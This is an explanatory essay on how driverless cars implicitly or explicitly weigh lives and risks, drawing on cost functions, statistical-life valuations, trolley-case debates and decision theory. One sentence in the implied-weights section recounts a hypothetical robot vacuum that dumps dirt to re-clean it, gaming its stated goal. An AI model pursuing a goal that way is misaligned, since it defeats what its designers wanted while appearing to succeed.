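# Whether self-driving cars must make explicit the trade-offs between human lives that drivers leave implicit

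## How a driverless car chooses a manoeuvre, and three meanings of an explicit trade-off

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving without a human. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state regulators' data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

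Driving at any useful speed puts people at risk, and better sensors do not remove all of that risk. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) notes that a passenger car at 100 km/h needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer about eight. Nobody can predict with certainty what every nearby road user will do in that time. Slower driving would reduce the danger, but few people would accept the longer journeys. Every driver therefore settles somehow how much danger to accept and who will bear it. Human drivers do this by habit and feel, and almost never put the result into words. The question is whether a self-driving car needs the result written down, as numbers or rules, or can also leave it unstated.

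### From sensors to steering

In one ordinary situation, a driverless car catches up with a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The driverless car can wait behind the cyclist, squeeze past inside its own lane, or cross the centreline, which gives the cyclist more room and the oncoming car less. Engineers have traditionally divided this choice into perception, prediction, planning and control. Some newer systems use a single neural network for several of these stages, so the stages are less distinct in those systems than in the description below.

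The car's perception software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The list is uncertain, both about what each object is and about where it is. The software might give a probability of 97 per cent to "cyclist" and the rest to "pedestrian" or "motorcycle", and it estimates the object's position with some margin of error. Somebody has to choose how much confidence is enough for the car to react, and that choice already involves a trade-off. A low threshold makes the car brake for plastic bags, and the driver behind may run into it, while a high threshold means the car will sometimes react late to a person.

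The car's prediction software assigns probabilities to what each object will do over the next few seconds. A cyclist will most likely ride straight on but may swerve round a pothole, and an oncoming driver may be speeding up. The car cannot avoid this uncertainty by treating every possible collision as certain. Goodall gives the example of a driver who approaches a queue of stopped cars at high speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the manoeuvre looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash. A car designed to guarantee safety would have to dodge many such drivers every day, which Goodall judged both impractical and dangerous.

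In planning, these probabilities meet penalties. The motion planner, the part of the software that compares possible paths and speeds for the next few seconds and picks one, often relies on a cost function. This is a formula that scores each path by adding up its penalties, and the lowest score wins. (A reward function is the same thing with the sign reversed.) For the cyclist, a very simple one might look like this:

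score = (collision penalty × chance of hitting the cyclist) + (collision penalty × chance of hitting the oncoming car) + (delay penalty × seconds lost)

Suppose the engineers set the collision penalty at 10 million points and the delay penalty at 0.1 points per second. These penalties and the probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Path | Chance of hitting the cyclist | Chance of hitting the oncoming car | Seconds lost | Score |
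|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 1 in 10 million | 0 | 20 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 |
| Squeeze past in lane | 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 |
| Cross the centreline | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million | 0 | 1 + 5 + 0 = 6 |

The car waits. If the engineers raise the delay penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 points, waiting scores 7 and the car pulls out instead. The decision switches at a penalty of 0.25 points. Only the penalty differs, while the road, sensor readings and predictions are the same.

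A real planner scores many more paths against many more terms, including comfort and lane position, and repeats the calculation several times a second. It may also use fixed limits or rankings in place of some penalties. The control system then turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. The car will not follow the path exactly on wet tarmac or in a gust of wind, so the planner has to leave some margin around the cyclist. The width of that margin is another numerical trade-off between the cyclist's safety and other people's time.

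The totals in the table do not show who bears the risk. Squeezing past puts nearly all of it on the cyclist. Crossing the centreline puts most of it on the people in the oncoming car and on the driverless car's own passengers, who at least have a vehicle body around them. Waiting delays the passengers and anyone stuck behind. Goodall distinguishes how much risk a vehicle accepts from how it divides that risk among the affected parties, and counts both as ethical decisions. A formula that only adds everything up also determines how the risk is divided, perhaps without any engineer having considered it.

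### The price of a small risk

Risk here means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. If a head-on crash has a severity of 10 million points, a 1 in 2 million chance of one is a risk of 5 points. A planner can then compare a likely scratch with an unlikely death, but only after somebody has scored both on the same scale.

Governments have long stated such trade-offs in money. The value of a statistical life is the amount people or governments will spend on small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts the figure for changes in prices and real incomes. The figure rests on the idea that people already trade safety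 against other things. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that avoiding injury and death is a significant factor in many private decisions, such as which job to take or which product to buy.

A US Coast Guard memorandum tries to prevent a misreading of the name. The department's figure for 2023, $13.2 million, reflects what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, or what they demand for facing one. It is not the price of any specific person's life. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, the amount is about $132 per person. If 100,000 people each pay $132 to remove such a risk, they spend $13.2 million in total and can expect one fewer death among them, though nobody will ever know whose death was prevented.

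That unknown person is a statistical life. An identified life belongs to a particular person in evident danger, such as a driver trapped in a burning car, and people will often spend far more on a rescue than the value placed on a statistical life would justify. A driverless car's choices fall between the two. Engineers who set a collision penalty are deciding about millions of future encounters, with no particular cyclist in mind. On the road, the cameras detect a particular cyclist, but the chance of harm to that person remains tiny. Trolley cases, thought experiments in which an agent must choose who dies and every outcome is certain, leave out these small probabilities.

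The official value of a life clearly favours waiting behind the cyclist. Suppose that any collision in the table would kill exactly one person. Crossing the centreline then saves twenty seconds but adds a 1 in 2 million chance of a death, which at $14.2 million per death comes to $7.10. Crossing would be worthwhile only if the people delayed by waiting valued their combined time at nearly $1,280 an hour. Alongside the value of life, the US Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses* lists a value of travel time, which it describes as a critical factor in some rulemaking.

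The department intends these figures for economic analyses of regulations and investments, so it does not follow that a planner ought to use them. Even for those analyses, the Coast Guard memorandum says that such sums are not the sole test of whether a regulation is justified. But the figures do show that an organisation can put explicit values on both sides of a trade-off between time and safety and keep using them for years.

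### How the question entered AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. The question of driverless cars entered it as one item on a long list in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), which was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Among the short-term priorities, under machine ethics, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked how an autonomous vehicle should trade a small probability of injuring a human against the near-certainty of a large material cost. They also asked how lawyers, ethicists and policymakers should engage the public on such matters, and whether such trade-offs should be "the subject of national standards".

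A car might face this choice on an icy street, where steering into a row of parked cars would certainly cause damage and braking in its lane would carry a slight chance of knocking over a pedestrian. Nobody has to die in either case, but choosing requires a view of how much damage is worth accepting to avoid a given chance of injury. The follow-up about national standards suggests that this might be for the public to decide, and not only the manufacturer.

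Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in a Quanta Magazine interview, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), that "real life is full of these tradeoffs" and that "we will have to build in these value functions". His example was a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and puts the cat in the oven because it has missed something obvious to any human. He allowed that machines could err on the side of doing nothing where people's values conflict, but thought this might be difficult. It is difficult for a driverless car because stopping in its lane creates a hazard for everyone behind it.

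Engineers could "build in" values without writing them out by hand. Russell hoped that machines could learn much of what they need through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from observed behaviour the reward function that the behaviour appears to maximise. A car that got its priorities this way would have a value function in its software that possibly nobody had ever declared or agreed to.

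### Implied, encoded and stated weights

Someone who says that self-driving cars must make their trade-offs explicit might mean that the cars' behaviour implies a weighting of harms, that their software contains one, or that someone has publicly stated one. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them can be true while another is false.

An implied weight is the relative importance of two harms that would make a driver's or a system's behaviour the best choice, whether or not anyone chose that weight. Goodall mentions drivers who cross the yellow line to give a cyclist more room. They are shifting risk from one person to another, though they may not believe they are making an ethical decision. On the odds in the table, a driver who pulls out to save twenty seconds acts as if one collision were no worse than 40 million seconds of delay, or about fifteen months. Most drivers would probably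 reject that figure, and some will have misjudged the gap, so the implied weight should not be read as a report of what the driver thought.

An encoded weight is a number, threshold or ranking of harms written into the software. In the cyclist example, the software assigns 0.1 points to each second of delay and 10 million to a collision, so one collision is as bad as 100 million seconds of delay. An engineer can read these penalties in the file but can't tell from them alone how the car will behave. Suppose the delay penalty is instead 0.3 points a second, and the prediction software puts the chance of a head-on crash at 1 in 2 million when it is really 1 in 200,000. The car pulls out to save 20 seconds. The encoded penalties make a collision as bad as about 33 million seconds of delay, but given the true odds, the car has behaved as if a collision were no worse than 4 million seconds of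 delay.

A number in the software also may not capture what the programmer wanted. Russell and his co-authors describe a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. That goal is wrong even though anyone can inspect it in the code.

A stated weight is one that a person or organisation has declared and can be asked to defend. An example is the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million. The department publishes the figure, the method behind it, and its chief economist's telephone number for questions. But the figure does not directly determine how any car drives. A manufacturer could endorse it in public and sell cars whose planners contain quite different numbers, or none.

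Whether self-driving cars must make these trade-offs explicit may therefore depend on whether the weighting in question is implied, encoded or stated. A car that sometimes waits behind cyclists and sometimes pulls out seems to have an implied weighting if its choices are consistent enough for a single weighting to fit them. Whether it has an encoded one depends on how engineers built the planner, and a network trained to copy human drivers might contain no number that anyone could identify as the weighting. Companies, legislators and regulators decide whether to state a weighting, and a company can choose not to disclose a number that its engineers see every day.

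## Whether the question arises outside rare crash dilemmas

Public discussion of the ethics of driverless cars often begins with an unavoidable crash. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives a typical example. A child runs into the road just before a tunnel. The car cannot stop in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its passenger. The example descends from the trolley case that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, in which a runaway tram is heading for five people. If cars only had to weigh lives in situations like these, the question would rarely arise, and manufacturers would have little to make explicit.

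### The case against the dilemma

Goodall lists the usual complaints about trolley cases. They allow only two options, fix the outcomes in advance, give the car complete information about its surroundings, and hardly anyone faces one. He accepts much of this. In the case where a car must hit either a child or a tunnel wall, a real car could swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, and the child might move just enough to survive. The outcomes of real crashes are also uncertain. A drunk passenger is twice as likely to die as a sober one, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old.

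Engineers tend to object that a well-designed car should never face such a dilemma. A 2016 Techdirt article is titled *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem', They've Already Screwed Up*. In Berk's *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (2024), David Margines, a product director at Waymo, says that putting AI in charge rules out many causes of accidents, such as speeding, exhaustion, distraction and intoxication. In August 2026 David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, went further and called the trolley problem a myth, because in theory a self-driving car could never be in a situation where it was unable to prevent the accident. Caradisiac, the French motoring site that reported this in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, questioned the claim with "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

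The site's doubt is reasonable. San Vicente (2026), in *3,1 fois moins d'accidents*, reports that the US insurers' road-safety institute found 68 per cent fewer crashes for Waymo's robotaxis than for human drivers. That large reduction still leaves about a third of the crashes. A pedestrian can also step out from behind a parked van when the car is too close to stop. The car could avoid this risk only by passing every parked van very slowly.

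*What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) makes the more modest argument that people in an emergency have so little time that they act on gut reaction, so there is little reason to demand more of a machine. It adds that if self-driving cars reduce deaths by 90 per cent, they also reduce trolley situations by 90 per cent. This doesn't follow, because the easiest crashes to eliminate may be the ones that drunk or distracted drivers cause, and those may have little in common with crashes in which every option is bad. But the paper makes a good point that if the cars would save many lives, a very rare emergency is a poor reason to keep them off the road.

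Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, bases her argument on how the software works. She expects driverless cars to use partially observed Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent that makes a series of decisions without observing everything around it. At each step the car has a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the possible states of its surroundings. It acts, receives new sensor readings and a reward or penalty, updates the belief and acts again. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Roff gives the example of a tired person with a paper to finish. A nap brings an immediate reward, but drinking coffee, finishing the paper and going to bed early brings more sleep in total.

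A trolley case, by contrast, consists of one decision made with full knowledge. Roff adds that a car that learns from rewards would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of practice runs at trolley-like situations, and somebody would have to specify the correct answer beforehand. Philosophers have not agreed on one, and surveys only measure what people think. "Unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help," she writes. This is a strong argument against programming cars with an answer to the tunnel case, but a much weaker argument that cars do not weigh harms, since the model she describes cannot choose anything without rewards and penalties.

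In 2016, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids pointed to several differences between trolley cases and real accidents. Basl and Behrends (2020) discuss two of them in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*. Trolley cases ignore the legal and moral liability of whoever makes the decision, and they treat outcomes as certain. Basl and Behrends reply that a thought experiment can include both liability and uncertainty. The switch might have only an 80 per cent chance of diverting the trolley, and the bystander might be subject to particular liability laws. They are right, but a trolley case with these additions begins to resemble the ordinary work of a motion planner.

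Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), also thinks trolley cases are a poor guide, and he looks instead at the ethics of mundane situations, such as turning across oncoming traffic or approaching a crossing with a restricted view. Cars do these things constantly, so a small design decision can affect many people.

### Moving small risks between people

Goodall also considers the ethics of ordinary driving. Choices about lane position, the gap beside a pedestrian and the distance to the car in front all carry some risk of a crash. In a driverless car, software makes these choices, and programmers may have written it years earlier.

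Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that every manoeuvre in regular traffic redistributes risk, and that "hitting the brakes" does not avoid this. Techdirt gave the example of an automated car that is so cautious about turning right at a red light that another driver rear-ends it.

A Google patent, *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), describes a car that identifies each nearby object and estimates when the two will be side by side. The car's computer sets a distance to keep during that period, based on the object's type, size and speed. On a crowded road the car may be unable to keep all these distances at once, so the computer gives each one a weight and looks for the safest compromise. It may give a motorcycle a larger weight and a wider gap than a bridge pillar, because the pillar will not move sideways. The distance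 to a pedestrian can be a hard limit, while the distance to a guard rail or a small car can be reduced.

In one of Dolgov and Urmson's examples, a self-driving car with a truck on one side and a small car on the other moves away from the middle of its lane, towards the small car. Their reason is that trucks tend to wobble. Goodall, who discusses a 2014 patent from the same family, presumes that the car moves because hitting a small car would do less harm. Dolgov and Urmson mention the severity of a crash when they explain the wide gap for motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians.

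For the people in the small car, the result is the same under either explanation. Goodall expects that over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, without either group having been consulted. He thinks this may be legal but seems unfair, though the public might accept it if the company explained how its software divides the risk and why.

The patent shows that Google's engineers had thought of encoding weights for different road users by October 2012, when the company applied for it, but it is not evidence that any car on the road behaves this way. Dolgov and Urmson do not state what the weights should be. They suggest that the distances could come from observations of human drivers.

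Following distance can shift risk in a similar way. A self-driving car might sensibly leave more room behind vehicles that do unusually heavy damage in collisions. Goodall warns that this could eventually lead to disproportionately more crashes with smaller, cheaper cars. If those cars mostly belong to people on low incomes, the policy would look discriminatory, even though its designers only wanted to improve safety.

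### One death in a billion passes

These shifts are tiny on any single trip. Krügel and Uhl take the idea of "statistical trolleys" from *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019). If the same traffic situation occurs a million times, some accidents will happen, and the way the cars drive affects who is in them. The bull bar in the title is a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects the vehicle but can make a collision worse for a pedestrian. If enough people fit bull bars, more pedestrians will suffer serious injuries, even though none of those people chose a victim.

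The same reasoning applies to the car between the truck and the small car. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a company runs a million driverless cars, and each drives between a truck and a small car 50 times a day. Suppose also that, per billion passes, moving slightly towards the small car causes one extra death among people in small cars and prevents one among everyone else, including the driverless car's own passengers.

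1,000,000 cars × 50 passes × 365 days = 18.25 billion passes a year

18.25 billion passes × 1 death per billion passes = about 18 deaths a year

The total number of deaths does not change. About 18 people in small cars die each year who would otherwise have lived, and about 18 other people survive.

*Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives a US rate of 1.19 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. At that rate, there would be about 143 deaths a year if each of the million cars covered 12,000 miles, so a shift of 18 would be about an eighth of the total. But the effect would be very hard to detect in a smaller fleet. With the same invented figures, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles would include about 410 million passes, and the shift would be less than half a death. The real effect may also be much smaller than one in a billion.

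A human driver with the same habit would make about 900,000 passes in 50 years and have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever shifting a death. A million such drivers would together shift as many deaths as the fleet. But human habits vary, and nobody sets them for everyone. A company can change the gap in all its cars with a software update and can estimate the consequences beforehand.

Krügel and Uhl ran a representative survey in Germany to test what people think of a self-driving car keeping to the exact middle as a way to stay neutral. Each participant saw the car between two other road users and could move it to any of 99 positions. The participants learned that a collision was very unlikely, that the middle position made one least likely, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and took part.

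When the cars on either side each held one person, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, they placed it on average closer to the car with fewer people, accepting a higher chance of a crash in return for fewer deaths if one happened. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car. They gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though that difference could be due to chance.

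The survey is a limited guide to real driving because few collisions kill everyone involved, and a car's sensors may not be able to count the people in the next lane. But the participants evidently saw a choice to make in ordinary traffic, and many did not want the car simply to minimise the number of crashes.

### What trolley cases can still test

Trolley cases can be useful even if they never occur on the road. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends them as a way to isolate particular questions, such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. He adds that programmers, unlike drivers in an emergency, have time to get the answer right. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Geoff Keeling argues that the cases are relevant even if they never happen, because they can help test moral principles that also apply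 to situations that do.

Goodall tests the principle that a car should always maximize overall safety with a case in which it must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The car would always hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find this unfair, which suggests either that the principle is too simple or that the car should ignore helmets. The same objection would apply if the car routinely drove a little closer to riders with helmets.

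Basl and Behrends, however, think it is a mistake to build verdicts on particular trolley cases directly into cars, including the verdicts that visitors give on the Moral Machine, an MIT website about imagined accidents. They imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants to devote half of the training data to unavoidable accidents. The other wants to leave them out, because training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving and cause more accidents. If the second programmer is right, the car that saves the most lives overall might, in some very rare emergency, hit five people instead of one.

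The critics have a good case against the idea that a car will pick its victim, but none of their arguments removes the need to divide risk among road users. Even if Twohig is right and no driverless car ever has to choose between two deaths, engineers still have to decide how much room a car gives a cyclist and how fast it passes a row of parked vans. Roff wants to drop trolley cases from the discussion, but she accepts that engineers must set priorities or trade-offs when a car's objectives conflict. She also wants them to be open about how they do it.

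## Whether acting under uncertainty forces a system to weigh lives

Engineers can accept that a car divides risk among road users and still deny that it weighs lives. A car that stays 1.5 metres from cyclists, they might say, is only keeping its distance. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, contains several results that seem to rule this reply out. Together they support an argument in five steps:

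1. A car in traffic must choose between actions without knowing how they will turn out, and its choices affect who may die and how long journeys take.
2. A well-designed car wastes nothing: no other available way of driving would reduce one harm without increasing another.
3. Any way of driving that wastes nothing minimises some weighted sum of the harms.
4. A well-designed car therefore acts on a weighting of lives.
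5. A car that acts on a weighting must contain it, and its makers should be able to state it.

Critics of trolley cases do not dispute step 1, since ordinary traffic is full of such choices. The other steps are less secure. They depend on what it means for behaviour to imply a weight, and a single decision to brake is the simplest example of this.

### The weight behind a braking threshold

Suppose a car detects something ahead that could be a person or a plastic bag, and its software puts the probability of a person at p. The car can brake hard or carry on. Let C_f be the cost of a needless stop and C_m the cost of hitting someone, and suppose that the right action in either case costs nothing. Then:

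expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × C_f

expected cost of carrying on = p × C_m

Braking is the cheaper option when p × C_m is greater than (1 − p) × C_f, which rearranges to:

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same threshold for any system that sorts cases into two classes, and credits the reasoning to Elkan. Braking whenever the probability that a person is ahead exceeds 1 per cent is the best rule only if hitting someone is 99 times as bad as a needless stop. The engineers may have chosen 1 per cent because it worked well on a test track, without thinking about a ratio.

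The same reasoning applies in medicine. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

For a car, a ratio of 99 looks far too low. If every collision with a person were fatal and a death cost $14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure, that ratio would imply that a needless stop costs about $143,000. If a needless stop instead cost $10 in delay and annoyance, the car should brake at a probability of about 1 in 1.4 million, and it would stop so often that it could hardly drive. The threshold can be higher partly because braking risks a rear-end crash, which raises C_f, and partly because the car will take another reading a fraction of a second later. If the object is still far away, waiting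 for that reading uses little stopping distance and may show that the object is a bag. The formula treats braking as a single, final decision, so nobody can infer the price of a life from a threshold without knowing how much time the car had left.

Uber's test cars had a setting that involved a similar trade-off by delaying emergency braking. One of these cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that when the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber said that without the delay, false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. In Tempe the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was moving at about 70 km/h, and the car travelled about 19 metres before the delay ended. A longer delay prevents more needless stops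 but also makes more necessary stops late. However, one cannot infer from the one-second delay how Uber's engineers valued a pedestrian's life, because they expected the human operator to take over in an emergency.

### The weight behind a passing gap

A car that passes a cyclist chooses from a continuous range of gaps, and a wider one can shift risk from the cyclist to people in oncoming cars. Let D_c(g) be the expected number of cyclists' deaths per pass at gap g, and D_o(g) the expected number of deaths among people in cars. If the planner minimises w_c × D_c(g) + w_o × D_o(g), a tiny move in either direction from the best gap makes no difference to the total:

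w_c × D_c′(g) + w_o × D_o′(g) = 0

and therefore:

w_c / w_o = −D_o′(g) / D_c′(g)

The terms with a prime are marginal risks, the change in expected deaths for each extra centimetre of clearance from the cyclist. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving 10 cm further from the cyclist than usual would prevent two cyclists' deaths per 10 billion passes but cause six deaths among car occupants. If the car's usual position is the best one, a cyclist's death must carry three times the weight of a car occupant's. A car that weighted them equally would pass a little closer to the cyclist, where another 10 cm of clearance would cause as many deaths as it prevented.

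*Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) derives the general form of this condition, in which the marginal risks, each multiplied by its weight, add up to zero. The risks can include being late, making passengers uncomfortable and getting a fine. Recovering the weights from a finished system can also start from this condition, but it holds only if the behaviour is optimal for the road in question.

In Bontempi's example, engineers train a self-driving car in the deserts of Arizona, where collisions are unlikely, and someone then uses it in the centre of Naples. An Italian who accepts its driving style implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than the designers intended, although nobody has changed the software.

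The same thing can happen within one city if an engineer fixes the gap between car and cyclist at 1.5 metres everywhere. On a road with no oncoming traffic, another 10 cm would have almost no downside, so by not leaving it the car acts as if the cyclist's life hardly counted. On a narrow road full of vans, the same gap may imply that the cyclist counts for far more than anyone else. The implied weight then differs from road to road, and somebody bears more risk as a result.

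### The price of inconsistency

Suppose a company sets its cars' speeds separately for highways and residential streets. On highways, the speeds it chooses add one expected death for every 100,000 hours of travel time saved. On residential streets, they add one for every 1,000,000 hours. The engineers could slow the cars on highways until passengers lose 100,000 hours, which would prevent one expected death. They could then speed the cars up on residential streets until passengers regain those hours, which would cause 0.1 expected deaths. Total travel time would be the same, with 0.9 fewer expected deaths.

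The calculation assumes that the changes are small enough to leave the two rates roughly constant. Larger changes would bring the rates closer together, and the company could keep saving lives without adding travel time until the rates were equal. A company that only wants to save as many lives as possible for a given amount of travel time therefore has to use one exchange rate everywhere. At $14.2 million per death, the company initially valued an hour at $142 on highways and $14.20 on residential streets.

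*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes the argument with a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about how many lives it saves. He can spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three lives, or $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one. If his choices don't fit any single price per life, he could save more people by spending the same money differently.

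He need not have a price in mind. He might rearrange his spending until he can't see how to save anyone else. His choices need not imply an exact price either. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and has no options in between, his choices fit any price in between. Similarly, if a car brakes at a 2 per cent probability of a person and carries on at 0.5 per cent, and nobody has observed it at probabilities in between, its behaviour implies only that it weights hitting someone between 49 and 199 times as heavily as a needless stop.

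The pattern can fail when options are large and indivisible. With $4 million left, the administrator may have to spend it on saving eight lives because he can't afford to save fifteen for $5 million. Engineers can adjust a car's speed in very small steps, so this exception matters less for driving than for decisions such as whether to fit another sensor.

A better defence of the company's two exchange rates is that the victims differ. People who die on highways are mostly in vehicles, while the victims on residential streets include children on foot who gain nothing from the car's speed. If the company counts a pedestrian's death as ten times as bad as a motorist's, preventing one motorist's death while causing 0.1 pedestrian deaths is no improvement, so its two rates are consistent. But the company must also use the factor of ten elsewhere. If its cars use a factor of only three when choosing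 a passing gap, the engineers could again save people in one group without losing anyone in the other.

Step 2 of the argument therefore sets a demanding standard. Finding a way of driving that wastes nothing would mean comparing every possible adjustment on every kind of road, and *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation to be practical. Real cars surely waste some safety, and to that extent their behaviour fits no single set of weights.

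### Why a policy without waste has weights

Decision theorists call a policy undominated, or admissible, if no available alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. Step 3 rests on a geometrical argument about such policies. Imagine a chart on which every available driving policy is a point, with cyclists' expected deaths per year on one axis and motorists' on the other. The undominated policies lie along the bottom-left edge. If that edge has no dents, a straight line can touch it at any chosen point while every other policy lies on the line or above it. The slope of the line gives the weights. With more than two kinds of harm the line becomes a plane or a hyperplane, hence the name "supporting hyperplane". If r₁(d), r₂(d) and so on are the amounts of each harm under the chosen policy d, then for every other available policy e:

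w₁r₁(d) + w₂r₂(d) + … ≤ w₁r₁(e) + w₂r₂(e) + …

Polson and Zantedeschi prove this in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) for a finite number of dimensions and finite risks. The weights cannot be negative, but some can be zero. A car that ignored cyclists except to break ties could therefore be undominated, so the result does not guarantee that the weights are decent.

The "no dents" condition is called convexity, and the argument fails without it. Suppose a company can choose between three policies (again with invented numbers):

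| Policy | Cyclists' deaths per year | Motorists' deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

Neither A nor B dominates C, but no weights make C the best choice. With equal weights, C scores 12 and the others score 10, where lower is better, and unequal weights always favour A or B. A company that adopted C would therefore have an undominated policy that doesn't imply any weights.

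If the company randomly assigned A to half of its trips and B to the other half, it could expect five deaths in each group, which is better than C for both groups. A fleet that makes millions of trips could easily do this. But a regulator might object to cars that treat cyclists differently at random, and if it banned the mixture, C would be undominated again.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem uses the same geometry, but its dimensions are possible states of the world, such as "person ahead" and "bag ahead". Let R₁(d) be the expected loss from decision rule d if the first state is the true one, R₂(d) the expected loss in the second, and so on. Every undominated rule then minimises

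q₁R₁(d) + q₂R₂(d) + …

for some set of probabilities q, or is the limit of a series of rules that do. People sometimes cite this theorem as proof that a rational agent must have values, but the weights it supplies are probabilities. The losses, including how bad it is to hit a person, are there from the start. Behaviour alone can't separate the two, since a car that brakes late may have a low cost for hitting people or a low estimate of the chance that anyone is there.

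*On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) recounts that Wald had to assume a strong form of continuity and a compact set of possible states (roughly, one with no missing limits). Without compactness, or if the set of achievable risks lacks part of its lower edge, some undominated rules may not minimise any ordinary weighted sum, according to *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021). *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores the result by allowing infinitely small probabilities. These complications make little difference to a car that chooses from a finite list of speeds and gaps.

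John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. *There are no coherence theorems* sets out their four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or to be indifferent between them. Under transitivity, if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into A and B, with the same probability, does not reverse a preference between them. Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. If preferences satisfy all four axioms, and only then, there is a utility u for each outcome such that the agent prefers lotteries with a higher

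p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

where the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes.

The continuity axiom forces a comparison between lives and minutes. A car's owner presumably prefers arriving on time to arriving a minute late, and much prefers arriving late to killing someone. By continuity, there must be some chance of killing someone that is small enough for the owner to accept it in order to arrive on time. Anyone who drives to work faster than walking pace already accepts a small chance of killing someone to save time.

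John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 extends the result from one agent to many people. Suppose that every road user has preferences that satisfy the four axioms, and so does a planner, here perhaps a regulator or a car company. Suppose also that the planner prefers an option whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The planner's ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

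W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

The theorem attaches weights to people, which seems to be what step 4 needs, but it does not determine what those weights are. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) points out that the weights can be absorbed into the utility functions. A planner who gives everybody a weight of one has not necessarily treated them equally, because the result also depends on how the planner has scaled each person's utility.

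Harsanyi's critics have long objected that a sum takes no account of fairness, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces this debate through several decades of work on distributional equity. For example, if the self-driving car between a truck and a small car shifts about 18 deaths a year from other road users to people in small cars, a sum that weights every death equally stays the same. A planner who thinks the shift unfair would have to count the unfairness as a further harm or reject one of Harsanyi's conditions.

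### Values that resist a common scale

Completeness is the most doubtful of these conditions. Someone who can't choose between two options may be indifferent, or may have what *There are no coherence theorems* calls a preferential gap. To tell which, we can improve one option slightly. A person who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take either pot if it gains another dollar. But a person torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may be just as torn when a dollar comes with the egg. The philosopher Joseph Raz regarded this as the mark of incommensurable values, which no common scale can measure. A company might be similarly torn between two settings for its cars, one safer for cyclists and the other safer for passengers.

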